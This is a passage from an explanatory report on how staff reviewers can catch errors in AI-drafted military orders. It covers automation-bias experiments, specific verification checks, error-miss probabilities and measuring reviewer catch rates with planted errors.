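The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, participants answered 32.6% correctly with the time limit and 46.9% without it. They followed wrong advice about equally often, 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The limit seems to have reduced accuracy mainly by making the right answer harder to find. Across the experiments, when people under time pressure received wrong advice, they rejected it but still answered incorrectly 13.8% of the time, although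 this may include people who ran out of time. A hurried officer could likewise notice a wrong grid reference and replace it with another wrong one.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a way to make participants more careful. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, but still accepted more than half. Because they received both payment and feedback, it's unclear how much each helped.

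A section chief who is responsible for an order has more reason to be careful than someone solving puzzles for a few cents. But the puzzles contained everything needed to check the answer, while a reviewer has to open the sources. The miss rate for staff products could therefore be higher or lower than for the puzzles.

Too little trust is also dangerous. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Telling reviewers to distrust the machine in general may therefore lead them to reject true facts, whereas comparing a fact with its source can show whether it is true.

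### Checks on a finished draft

None of the experiments above tested the following checks on military orders. The table shows which errors each check should catch, based on how the check works.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each claim to a source | Inventions, and claims that contradict their source | Errors in the source itself |
| Look up each cited paragraph | Invented references, misdescribed rules, replaced manuals | A false rule with no reference |
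| Compare names by program | Invented units and control measures | A real unit with the wrong task |
| Recalculate times | Wrong sums, mixed time zones | A correct sum based on the wrong speed |
| Plot coordinates | Swapped or badly mistyped grid references | Errors too small to see on the map |
| Ask an independent second reader | Wrong conclusions, omitted conditions | Mistakes that both readers make |

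**Tracing claims.** The reviewer splits the draft into single claims. For each one, the reviewer records the source document, the page and the exact words relevant to it, then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. Copying the exact words requires the reviewer to open the document and lets a program confirm later that the words are there. Someone then has to find a source for each claim marked "not found" or remove the claim.

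Researchers used a similar method to grade the legal research tools, though a second grader sometimes disagreed with the original grades. For the ship report, this check would have required a manifest line or an intercept mentioning nuclear components.

Reviewers look up each reference to check that the cited paragraph exists, that it says what the draft claims and that the edition is still in force. A program with a list of current publications can check the first and last points, but a person should read the paragraph to check the second. The Army's doctrine directorate wants people to review every line, but such a program could have caught the outdated manual behind the directorate's test question without an expert.

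**Comparing names.** A program collects every unit and control measure in the draft. Let D be the set of names in the draft, P the set in the higher headquarters' order and B the set that the brigade has approved for itself. Two lists are then useful:

- D − (P ∪ B) contains names that are in the draft but in neither approved set. A person has to confirm or remove each one.
- P − D contains names from the higher order that the draft leaves out. Some of them won't concern the brigade, but others may be omissions.

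The program has to treat "2-912 IN" and "2nd Battalion, 912th Infantry" as the same unit. It should not correct near matches automatically, because 1-912 Infantry may also exist. The section chiefs at the Joint Readiness Training Center caught wrong designations and invented control measures with no reported use of such a program. A program would do the comparison in seconds and without fatigue, but no trial described here measures how much it would help.

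A program can check the times in a draft by recalculating them. Suppose a draft says that a convoy leaves at 2140, travels 54 km and arrives at 2310, which implies a speed of 36 km/h. If the movement table sets the speed at 30 km/h, the journey takes 108 minutes and the convoy arrives at 2328. The program should take the distance and speed from the movement table, because the draft's figures may be wrong. It should also convert every time to one zone. If an order gives one unit 0200 Greenwich time and another 0200 local time in a country three hours ahead of Greenwich, the two units will act three hours apart.

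A reviewer plots every grid reference on a map and compares it with the description. A bridge should be on a river or a road, and a friendly command post should not be behind enemy lines. Reversing the two halves of 3412 7856 moves the point 44.44 km east and 44.44 km south, about 63 km in all. A program can flag any point outside the unit's boundary, which would catch most swaps this large. These checks are needed because even the best model in the geographic tests scored well below 100% at converting coordinates.

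A second reader can check a claim by working from the question and the sources, without seeing the draft or the model's reasoning. For the ship, the question could have been "What was this ship carrying, and how do we know?" The reader writes an answer, and someone compares it with the report. Doing this for a whole order would take too long, so a staff could reserve it for claims that would lead troops to move, open fire or board a ship.

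The puzzle results offer some support for this method, because people without a chatbot did better than people with a faulty one. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question and independently verify the machine's output. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Using a second language model to check the work would cost less, but models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

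### How many errors get through

Suppose a draft contains six errors and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The reviewer therefore misses at least one error in about three out of four drafts, and an average of 1.2 errors per draft. To have a 90% chance of catching all six errors, the reviewer would need to catch each one about 98.3% of the time.

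The result changes when the errors or the reviewer's days differ, even if the average catch rate remains 80%.

| Situation | Chance of catching all six |
|---|---|
| One reader catches every error 80% of the time | 26% |
| Four errors are easy (95%) and two are hard (50%) | 20% |
| The reader is alert half the time (95%) and tired half the time (65%) | 41% |
| Two independent readers each catch every error 80% of the time | 78% |

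The 41% chance of catching all six errors is higher than 26%, but it is an average over good and bad days. When the reader is tired, the chance is under 8%. The 78% for two readers also depends on their not tending to miss the same errors.

Programs reduce the number of errors people have to find. If a name comparison and a recalculation reliably catch three of the six, one reader has a 51% chance of finding all of the other three, and two independent readers have an 88% chance. The readers can also spend more time on the claims that no program can check.

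### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The 80% is an assumption, and none of the evidence described here gives a real figure for staff products. A headquarters could measure its own by having someone outside the review insert errors into a copy of a draft and record where they are. The reviewers know that the copy contains planted errors, but not how many or where. After they finish, the organiser counts how many they found.

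A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they find 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they find 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. A staff could reach 100 by planting ten errors in each of ten exercise orders.

The organiser should count each kind of error separately. A reviewer who finds all ten invented names but only two of ten omitted conditions has an overall detection rate of 60%, which doesn't reflect the rate for either kind. The planted errors also need to resemble those that models make, because reviewers would catch absurd mistakes too easily. The best examples come from the staff's own earlier drafts, so the staff has a reason to keep the faulty versions.

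The same test can also give an estimate of how many genuine errors remain. If reviewers find 80% of the planted errors and also eight genuine ones, the draft probably had about ten genuine errors, so about two remain. This assumes that the genuine errors were no harder to find than the planted ones.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As models improve, reviewers will find fewer mistakes and may stop looking as hard, so regular planted errors would give them something to find. Reviewers could also get immediate feedback on what they missed. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, this kind of feedback, together with payment, roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong answers.

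A staff that plants errors in a draft should use a copy kept separate from the live order. If it plants them in the live draft, it has to remove every one before the commander signs, because a battalion that receives a false grid reference will go to the wrong place whether a model invented it or an officer planted it.
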